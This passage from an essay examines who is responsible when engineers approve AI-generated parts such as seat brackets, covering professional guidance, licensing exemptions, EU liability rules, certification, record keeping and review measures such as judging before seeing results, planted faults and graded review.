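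1. **Was it ethical to write the report with AI?** Partly. The engineer was competent and checked the text thoroughly, but uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations.
2. **Was it ethical to produce the plans with AI?** Using the tool was acceptable in itself. Sealing and delivering its output without maintaining responsible charge was not.
3. **Did the engineer have to tell the client?** No, unless the contract required it, though the board encouraged engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

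The second answer matters most for generated parts, and it is persuasive because the engineer had the knowledge to find the missing safety features but didn't look closely enough. The other two answers are less persuasive. The board treated entering data into an open-source tool as similar to publishing it, but an engineer can run open-source software on a private computer. The board also stated in its discussion that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant telling the client, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion on disclosure.

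The board also compared AI to an engineering intern, whose suggestions an engineer should challenge before accepting. The Institution of Structural Engineers in Britain advises members to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior, but warns that models are overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. This seriously limits the comparison, since supervisors rely on juniors to say when they are unsure.

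The opinion is ethical guidance. It is not a disciplinary finding, and state boards don't have to follow it.

### What other professional bodies require

ASCE's *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgment. A statement NCEES adopted in 2025 calls for independent checks and clear records of methods, data and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the NCEES statement to engineers in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but noted that it was not state law. The Texas board decided in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) that its existing rules were adequate. Texas licensees may use AI, but they must review its output and must not use it for work they are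 not competent to do.

PEGNL, the engineering regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, warns in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) that engineers can't blame software or use it as a defense in disciplinary proceedings. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator has adopted as a guideline, requires a separate professional to review work that a risk assessment rates high-risk.

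The two regulators disagree about AI tools whose reasoning engineers can't inspect. British Columbia's regulator tells engineers not to rely on AI in safety-related projects unless they understand the reasoning behind its output. Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator accepts that this may be impractical for language models and expects more independent review instead. The second approach seems better suited to generated parts, because an engineer can't explain why a model made a bolt hole 6.0 millimeters wide instead of 6.6, but can measure the hole. Newfoundland and Labrador also requires engineers to tell clients when AI materially influences the work, while British Columbia has no explicit rule on disclosure.

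Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) describes sign-off as a personal responsibility that engineers can't delegate to a tool. It recommends only a basic review when AI is used to tidy up text, but formal verification, traceable assumptions and independent review when AI influences a design decision. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* points out that many countries require "competent persons" to carry out design, and asks whether a firm that uses AI to design still meets that requirement.

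Other British bodies have responded. In February, the Engineering Council (2026) and the Royal Academy of Engineering updated their joint ethical principles, which ask engineers to consider fully the risks of technologies such as AI. Traviss (2026) reports in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering* that CIBSE, the building-services institution, published a position statement on AI in November.

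Nearly all of these bodies agree that the engineer remains responsible, but they offer little evidence that engineers can reliably do the checking this requires.

### Engineers who need no license

Most of these rules don't apply to the people who design manufactured products in the United States. Many states have an industrial exemption, which lets a manufacturer's employees design its products without a license. California, for example, exempts industrial companies' work on their own products, except civil engineering. By a common estimate, about a fifth of US engineers are licensed. NCEES favors broader licensing. Its definition of engineering includes products and machines that may affect public safety, and it lists no exemption for industry.

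GM's engineers would therefore not normally need anyone's seal on a seat bracket. The company answers for it through product liability and safety regulation.

A gas accident near Boston in September 2018 supports the case against such exemptions. A work crew shut off an old gas main that still had pressure sensors attached. The sensors registered falling pressure, so the control equipment sent in more gas, and the resulting fires and explosions killed one person. The engineering plan had not included moving the sensors. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Massachusetts end its license exemption for utilities, and the state began requiring a licensed engineer's seal on such plans. The omission resembles a missing load case, though an engineer sealing the plan might still have overlooked it.

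Manufacturers can reply that they test a product before selling thousands of copies, while a change to a gas network happens only once. This is a good argument for a mass-produced bracket but a weaker one for a single printed part that a company puts straight into use, and generative tools make such parts cheaper to design.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. An injured person has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The directive covers injuries and property damage, except damage to property used only for professional purposes. If a broken bracket destroys a factory's equipment, the factory must therefore rely on its contract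 or other law.

The directive counts software as a product, including cloud software. It also covers digital manufacturing files, which contain the information a machine such as a mill or 3D printer needs to make an object. Its preamble gives the example of a company supplying a defective CAD file that is used to print a harmful object. A design firm that sells a generated bracket as a ready-to-print file could therefore be liable even if it never makes anything physical.

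The liability of the design software's maker is less clear. If a bug in an optimizer made every bracket too weak, an injured person could argue that the software was a defective product that caused the injury. But the software is not a component of the bracket, and an engineer's decisions come between the two. Courts will have to decide whether the software still counts as a legal cause of the injury. If the software worked as documented and the engineer entered the wrong load, the claim would most likely be against the bracket's manufacturer, which can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

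Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they presume the product was defective. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. A company that can't explain how a bracket was designed may therefore be in a worse position than one with a clear record of an honest mistake.

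Member states have to put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, although judges must interpret existing law to match it where they can. Countries may also, within limits, deny manufacturers the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, so manufacturers need to check the law in each country where they sell. Great Britain keeps its 1987 law, which is based on the old directive.

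### The AI Act's human-oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it specifically mentions automation bias as something overseers should be aware of. But the duty generally doesn't cover engineering design tools. The Act's high-risk categories include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that works as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. AI that controlled a lift's emergency brake could qualify, but a program that shapes a lift bracket does not, because it is not a component of the lift.

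The duty was due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028. These dates matter little to a company that uses AI only to design brackets.

### Certification of the part

Safety regulators mostly look at evidence about the product, whether a person or software designed it. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. For a lap and shoulder belt, the anchorages must hold 3,000 pounds (13.3 kilonewtons) on each section of the belt at the same time. The requirement is the same for GM's generated bracket and the welded one it was meant to replace. It is also a useful independent check because the regulator, rather than the engineer who set up the software, specifies the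 load.

Aircraft manufacturers must justify most loads themselves. Under US rules for large aircraft, the structure must withstand the highest load expected in service without harmful permanent deformation, and generally 1.5 times that load for three seconds without failing. If the three-hole bracket were an aircraft part with a highest expected load of 36 kilonewtons (kN), it would have to hold 54 kN. If the manufacturer wrongly used 12 kN, a test at 18 kN would show very little about whether the bracket was strong enough. The Federal Aviation Administration therefore requires evidence for each critical load condition as well as for the strength of the part.

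The rules allow manufacturers to rely on calculation alone only if the structure is similar to ones for which the method has proved reliable. An unusual generated shape may therefore need physical tests that a conventional bracket would not. The rules also require statistical evidence of material strength. If a part's failure would leave nothing else to carry the load, 99% of the material must generally be at least as strong as the value used in the design, with 95% confidence. This evidence would help with the problem McClelland found at NASA, where the predicted strength of printed brackets relied on data sheets.

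Medical-device makers must record what a device has to do, verify that the design meets those requirements, and validate that the device works for its users. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2017 guidance on 3D-printed devices describes implants fitted to individual patients. The manufacturer defines a range of permitted dimensions and tests the worst case, and software can then shape each implant within that range. A similar approach might work for families of generated brackets, but it would be much harder for the AI-designed stent, because the worst combination of its roughly 1,650 adjustable values is hard to identify.

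Certification is therefore strongest where regulators set the load or examine how the manufacturer chose it. They usually do neither for a workshop's jig.

### What records should a company keep?

If a generated bracket breaks years later, an investigator needs to know what the engineer asked for and what the software did. Grosser recommends fixing random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices), locking model versions, and recording prompts and constraints. British Columbia's regulator asks for the tool's version, test cases, inputs and outputs. It warns that some AI systems give different results for identical inputs, and that a new version can also change the results.

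For a generated bracket, a useful record would contain:

- the source of each load, and who confirmed it
- the set-up file, including whether a force applies to each hole or to all of them together
- the software version, mesh, random seed and other settings
- for text-to-CAD, the written request and the program that the model generated
- the reason for choosing that design, and every later change by hand
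- the checks and test results, and who approved the part

The generated program matters because a vendor may withdraw an AI model long before the bracket wears out. Running the saved program should rebuild the part without the model, while a new model may produce something different from the old request.

Companies may need these records for a long time. British Columbia requires engineers to keep them for at least 10 years after a project ends or, in continuing work, after a document is no longer in use. Under the EU directive, an injured person generally has up to 10 years from the date the particular item went on the market to bring a claim, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. If a company designs a bracket in 2027 and sells the last one in 2035, claims could arrive until 2045, and in some cases 2060.

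A reproducible design isn't necessarily safe. If the file has a load of 12 kN where it should have 36 kN, rerunning it would produce the same weak bracket every time. The source of the load is probably the most valuable entry in the record, because someone else can use it to find the mistake.

### Does a signature secure oversight?

Companies often reassure customers that a person approves every AI-generated design. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that such a person can become a "moral crumple zone." In her account, the human operator takes the blame for a failure, even if they had little control, and this protects the automated system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

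A later case fits her description fairly well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber had also given one person a monitoring job that people are known to do badly.

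Clear liability can give the signer a reason to check the design and the power to refuse to sign it. A licensed engineer can tell a manager that sealing an unchecked bracket could end her career, and the manager can't ask an unlicensed colleague to seal it. An engineer working under the industrial exemption has less leverage, because the company may be able to release the part without her.

Liability doesn't always make engineers check a design, however. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. A change to the hanger rods had doubled the load on one set of connections, and the engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connections would hold. Missouri revoked the licenses of two of the firm's engineers. They had the authority and knowledge to do the calculation, so they were not in a moral crumple zone, but the risk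 of losing their licenses had not been enough to make them do it.

The closest disciplinary cases involving AI concern lawyers. In August 2026, the US patent office publicly reprimanded a patent attorney for submitting invented citations to the patent's own records (Nikolaidis, 2026, *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites*). The attorney had used a second AI tool to review the first one's work, according to *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026), but the errors still reached the court. The Board of Immigration Appeals suspended another lawyer for six months, matching a federal appeals court's suspension, for a brief with AI-invented content and false statements about his use of AI (*Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney*, 2026).

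These cases show that authorities will hold the signer responsible and that some signers still don't check. They can't show how many errors other lawyers caught because their own names were on the filings. An invented citation is also easier to prove than a poor engineering judgment, which may be one reason similar cases against engineers are hard to find.

Whether it is fair to blame an engineer for approving a faulty design depends largely on how much time and authority the engineer had. An engineer who has to approve 40 generated parts in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, which is too little to trace the loads and run a detailed simulation. If one of those parts fails, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the schedule. An engineer with two days for each part and the authority to reject it has far less excuse.

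NSPE wants to hold people who design, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to the same standards as licensed engineers. This would make some of the people who control how a design tool behaves responsible too. NSPE represents licensed engineers, so it has an interest in extending those standards. A software developer still couldn't know which loads a particular bracket will carry.

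## Measures that keep supervision effective

Holding engineers responsible for AI-generated parts doesn't give them the time, skill or information to find the faults. Researchers, regulators and designers have proposed many measures that might provide these, but only a few small studies have tested any of them on engineering work. Most of the supporting evidence comes from airport security, aviation and experiments with members of the public.

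| Measure | Failure it addresses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching the forces during set-up | Wrong or missing loads | Tested on 20 engineers |
| Showing performance numbers without pictures | Rejecting good designs that look odd | Tested on students |
| Judging before seeing the result | Following wrong output | Borrowed, mostly from tests on lay people |
| Load warnings and displays of what drove the shape | Mistakes in the set-up | Proposed |
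| Planting faults | Complacency and lack of feedback | Borrowed from airport security |
| Scheduled manual design | Skill decay | Borrowed from aviation |
| Protected modeling work for juniors | Failed skill formation | Proposed |
| Independent checker | Errors shared by the design and its check | Engineering practice, with borrowed tests |
| Review time that grows with output, and graded review | Too little time for dangerous parts | Partly required by regulators, with borrowed tests |

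### Judging before seeing the result

A design office can ask engineers to spend ten or fifteen minutes estimating the results by hand before opening them. The engineer sketches the load path through the part, writes down the total force at the supports and a rough mass, and then compares the results with her sketch and estimates.

For the bracket whose three bolt holes carry 12 kilonewtons (kN) each, the engineer would write down a total load of 36 kN. A solid arm 24 millimeters wide would have to be about 87 millimeters deep at the wall to carry that load at 120 megapascals. If the software was given only 12 kN, 50 millimeters would be enough, so the generated part would be lighter than she expected. But she may take the low mass as good news, because engineers expect an optimizer to save weight. The reaction forces, with which the supports hold the part in place, are a better test because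 they have to balance the load. Finite element programs report these forces, and if she wrote 36 kN and the program reports 12 kN, one of the two figures is wrong.

The best-known evidence for having people judge before they see an AI's answer comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In the study, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing.

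On questions where the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% with a forcing design, and 49% with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered just under half of the lost accuracy. Across all questions, people did about equally well with and without forcing (57% and 56%), which suggests that forcing also made them reject some good advice. Forcing is still worthwhile for a seat bracket, because a needless recheck does far less harm than a bad part.

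The three forcing designs in the experiment did about equally well, so it doesn't show that judging first is the best kind. Participants also found these designs more complex, and the participants who coped best with wrong advice tended to like and trust the system less. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people generally preferred to avoid mental effort. If the sketch is voluntary, engineers will probably stop making it over time, so the software could lock the results until the engineer enters an estimate.

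Newer tests have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people distinguish good AI advice from bad. Interventions of various kinds helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used lay participants. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

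Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks, some with a planted mistake such as a missing step. People who first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions missed fewer mistakes than people who considered what would happen if a step changed. But they did not do significantly better than people who got no questions, and their feedback was less accurate after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks. The paper's recommendation to ask about assumptions therefore has weak support.

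The evidence from engineering is more encouraging. In their study of voice assistants, Gmeiner and colleagues scored each ship-engine bracket design on five criteria. The 15 engineers with an assistant averaged 3.5 points, and the five without one averaged 1.0. Eight of the 15 entered the loads correctly, but none of the five did. One engineer sketched the forces correctly but entered them wrongly, then corrected the entry when the assistant pointed out the mismatch.

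Sessions with planning and sketching averaged 82 minutes, compared with 59 minutes without support. Once, a prompt asking about wrong loads led an engineer to change a correct load to a wrong one. The people playing the assistants knew the task well and could see the engineer's screen, so the study is better evidence for a knowledgeable helper than for a sketch alone.

A company can check whether it helps its own engineers to make a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. A medical review, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. If a design office kept similar records, it could count how often engineers abandoned a correct estimate after seeing the software's answer.

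### What the software shows

An AI's recommendation can change how much evidence people want before they say yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation, and a control group worked alone. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations said yes on weaker evidence.

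Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart (d′) from the threshold for saying yes (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true cases that get a yes, and F is the share of false cases that do. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

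In a design review, "yes" means approval. Suppose an engineer approves 84% of sound parts and 16% of faulty ones, so that d′ is 2 and c is 0. If c fell by 0.34, the largest shift in the experiment, and d′ stayed the same, she would approve 91% of sound parts and 25% of faulty ones. If half of all parts were faulty, her overall accuracy would fall only from 84% to 83%, but she would release about 60% more faulty parts.

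People who knew more about the task were just as susceptible. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as the control group but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given a plain recommendation. Word puzzles are very different from bracket designs, so the size of the shift may not carry over. Still, it seems wise to hide a green "pass" label until the engineer has recorded a judgment.

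Ranking can have a similar effect. In the gear-train study, *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design*, one experienced designer simply took the AI's top choice and became frustrated when it ranked all the options equally. Showing separate figures for mass, stress and cost would at least leave the engineer to weigh them.

After their drone experiment, Xu and colleagues recommended showing only a few designs at a time, letting users hide the pictures, and presenting the numbers first. They tested showing numbers alone, but not adding pictures later. Pictures can reveal faults such as a bolt with no room for a wrench, so engineers might use the numbers to make a shortlist and the pictures to check it for faults.

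The most useful warning would be about ambiguous loads. When an engineer selects three bolt holes and types 12 kN, the dialog could display "3 × 12 kN = 36 kN in total" and ask her to confirm it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. An engineer can check a force total that easily, but probably not a page of reasoning about every strut.

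Software could also show which limits determined the shape. Many optimizers already calculate a multiplier for each constraint, which estimates how much the result would improve if the engineer relaxed that constraint slightly. A multiplier of 50 grams per millimeter on the minimum thickness means walls 1 millimeter thinner would save roughly 50 grams. A multiplier of zero means the limit made no difference, so if the stress limit for the crash load has a multiplier of zero, the engineer should check whether she entered that load correctly. The display would cover only the load cases that someone had entered.

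Rejecting a part should also be easy. In the experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort, so one click could reject the part and reopen the set-up with the old inputs. Software vendors would have to make most of these changes, and there seem to be no published tests of them with engineers.

### Planted faults

Rare faults give reviewers little feedback and are easier to miss. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do.

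Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. The same paper describes training and monitoring as the main uses so far, so the system's widespread use doesn't prove that screeners catch more real threats.

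In a design office, a quality engineer could copy a sound part, insert a fault and send the copy through normal review. The fault might be the full force applied to each hole instead of divided among the holes, a missing sideways load, or a strut that blocks a wrench. She would keep a private list of the altered copies, and the release system would block every part on it.

Suppose reviewers check 300 real parts and 20 planted ones in three months. They catch 14 of the 20 planted faults, or 70%, and also find 9 real faults. If they catch real faults at the same rate, there were about 13 real faults and 4 got through. But 20 is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 48% to 85%:

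| Share of faults caught | Estimated real faults | Estimated faults released |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 19 | 10 |
| 70% | 13 | 4 |
| 85% | 11 | 2 |

The true uncertainty is even larger, because the nine real faults are also a small sample. Even so, if the company wants reviewers to catch 90% of faults, it should give reviews more time or add a step, such as comparing the force totals, because the whole interval lies below that target. If reviewers then catch 17 of the next 20 faults, the improvement could easily be due to chance. With 200 planted faults and the same 70% catch rate, the interval would narrow to 63% to 76%, but planting that many would take two and a half years at 20 faults every three months.

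Each reviewer gets far too few planted faults to be judged individually. If five equally good reviewers each get four planted faults and catch 70% on average, there is about a one in three chance that at least one reviewer will catch only a single fault or none. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* strongly recommends combining data into larger samples before assessing a screener.

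The score also depends on how difficult the planted faults are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors, including 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A company could inflate its reviewers' scores by planting only obvious faults, such as missing holes. Planting faults copied from its own past failures would be more informative.

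Reviewing the 20 planted parts at two hours each would take 40 hours every three months, plus the time to prepare them. That adds about 7% to the review work.

### Keeping skills in use

In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to preserve pilots' manual skills by letting them fly by hand when the workload is low and emphasizing hand flying in training. A design office could similarly ask each engineer to design one part every three months without generative tools and have a colleague mark it up. If each part takes two days, this uses eight days a year, or about 3.5% of working time. This adds less work if the company needs the part anyway.

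The pilots kept their manual skills but lost track of their position, which suggests that engineers should practice reasoning about a design more than operating the software. They should estimate the forces and predict the FEA result before running the analysis. Repeating CAD commands would mostly exercise the skill they need least. No study shows how much practice engineers need, or whether practicing on four parts a year would make a difference.

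A company could reserve for junior engineers real parts whose failure would do little harm, such as covers and jigs. A junior would model the part, get corrections from a supervisor and a machinist, then generate a version with AI and explain how the two differ. The company would lose some of the time the software saves, when training already costs it more. Experiments with programmers and school students support having people do some work without finished AI answers, but nobody seems to have tested this arrangement in a design office.

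### Independent checkers and graded review

An independent checker should start from the written requirement and make a separate load list. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) offers indirect evidence for using checkers who differ from each other. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, created by deleting information from a paper. The study did not count false alarms, which would also have accumulated across the systems.

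Several checkers may all overlook a missing load case. A list of what should be present could help, such as the loads a given type of part meets during transport, assembly, normal use and misuse. Repeating a standard simulation helps much less. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

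Review time has to grow with output. If each review takes four hours, 10 parts a month need 40 hours, but 50 parts need 200, more than a single engineer can provide. The company then has to add reviewers or approve fewer parts. The European Union sets a similar limit for airport screeners, who may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. The Swiss aviation-security research center CASRA (2018) describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Engineers can take breaks, so limiting their approvals per day probably matters more than limiting their minutes at the screen.

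A tool's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review its output needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's, presumably because the second better indicated which answers were doubtful.

Grading reviews by the consequence of failure directs the available hours to the most dangerous parts. British Columbia's regulator already requires a separate professional to review high-risk work. A company might use grades like these:

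| If the part fails | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| It is a nuisance | Cable clip, phone stand | Automatic checks and a comparison of force totals |
| Production stops or equipment breaks | Machine bracket away from people | Hand estimate, FEA of the final shape, second engineer for the loads |
| Someone could be hurt | Seat bracket, lifting hook | Independent load list and analysis, physical tests |

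Someone should set the grade before the software generates the part, when there is less pressure to choose a low grade. A part's size is a poor guide to its grade, since a small clip may hold a brake line.

A company should still give some low-grade parts, chosen at random, a full review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) supports this with a simulation of payment errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance program. It compares reviewing only the cases an AI flags with combining those reviews and ordinary ones. With a weaker AI, 17 jurisdictions reached their target through flagged cases alone and 25 through the combined method. With an AI that found every error it was assumed able to detect, the numbers were 21 and 27. The combined method depended less on the AI because ordinary reviews could find errors it had not flagged.

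### The Design Council's proposals

Several of these ideas also appear in a 2026 discussion paper from Britain's Design Council, Ramalingam, Hunter and Drew, in *The Centaur and the Minotaur*. In their "centaur" model, people frame the problem and AI supports them. In the "minotaur" model, AI frames the problem and people react to its options. They propose four actions:

1. Designers form their own judgment before they see AI output.
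2. Teams make the AI's assumptions visible and open to challenge.
3. Organizations protect juniors' learning through mentoring, structured critique and apprenticeship.
4. Leaders design the whole decision process, including who presents what to whom, and in what order.

The fourth proposal adds the most to the measures above. If a manager has already seen the software's shortlist, an engineer who objects has to argue against work that looks finished. A design review could instead begin with the engineer's load list and estimate before turning to the generated parts.

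Their main example of good practice is Zaha Hadid Architects. The firm's architects set the brief and constraints, take about 10% to 15% of the AI's output into 3D modeling, and develop it with traditional methods. The firm reports productivity gains of up to 50% in the middle stages of design. The low selection rate doesn't show that the architects keep the right designs. McClelland's NASA guide is a closer model for engineers because it specifies how to check a part, and parts, unlike concept images, may have to carry loads.

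Ramalingam and colleagues provide some evidence against relying on prompts alone. They describe an interface-design experiment that tested six ways to interrupt people's deference to AI. More than half of the participants still followed wrong recommendations, and asking designers to think more critically made them slower and less effective. They reasonably conclude that individual vigilance is not enough.

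It also accepts that AI may produce the first design in well-defined optimization problems. Shaping a bracket is such a problem once someone has set the loads and limits. Engineers should decide which loads matter before they run the software, because that decision is not well defined.

### When review cancels the saving

These checks can use up the time the software saves. If a tool saves 12 hours of modeling, the company still gains 4 hours when the extra review takes 8, but loses 4 when it takes 16. Only the extra review counts, because a seat bracket drawn by hand also needs an independent check and a crash test.

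*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a simple way to work out when checking everything saves time. In its experiment, an AI reviewer could check nine lines of a financial statement in 3 minutes each, or 27 minutes in total. A missed error added 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every line therefore saved time on average if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the statements contained an error.

Engineering reviews don't catch everything, so the calculation needs one more term. A review pays if a released fault would cost more than

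review cost / (fault rate × share of faults caught).

Suppose an extra 8-hour review of a part costs $800, 2% of parts are faulty and reviewers catch 70% of the faults. The review saves money on average if a released fault would cost more than about $57,000. That would justify a review to prevent a vehicle recall, but not to prevent a broken jig that costs $2,000 to replace. A company shouldn't use this calculation to decide how many injuries to accept, so parts that could hurt someone need a full review whatever the result.

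Cheap parts can still get a short check. When the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* could check only one line, it found about a third of the planted errors, roughly twice as many as it would have by picking a line at random. Comparing the force totals for a jig takes a minute and checks for a common mistake.

Losing time on review can also be worthwhile if the generated part is better. Sixteen hours at $100 an hour cost $1,600, or less than 2 cents per part if the company makes 100,000 brackets. Each bracket may also be lighter for as long as it is used. For a single bracket on a machine that never moves, saving weight is worth little, and the engineer may as well draw it by hand.
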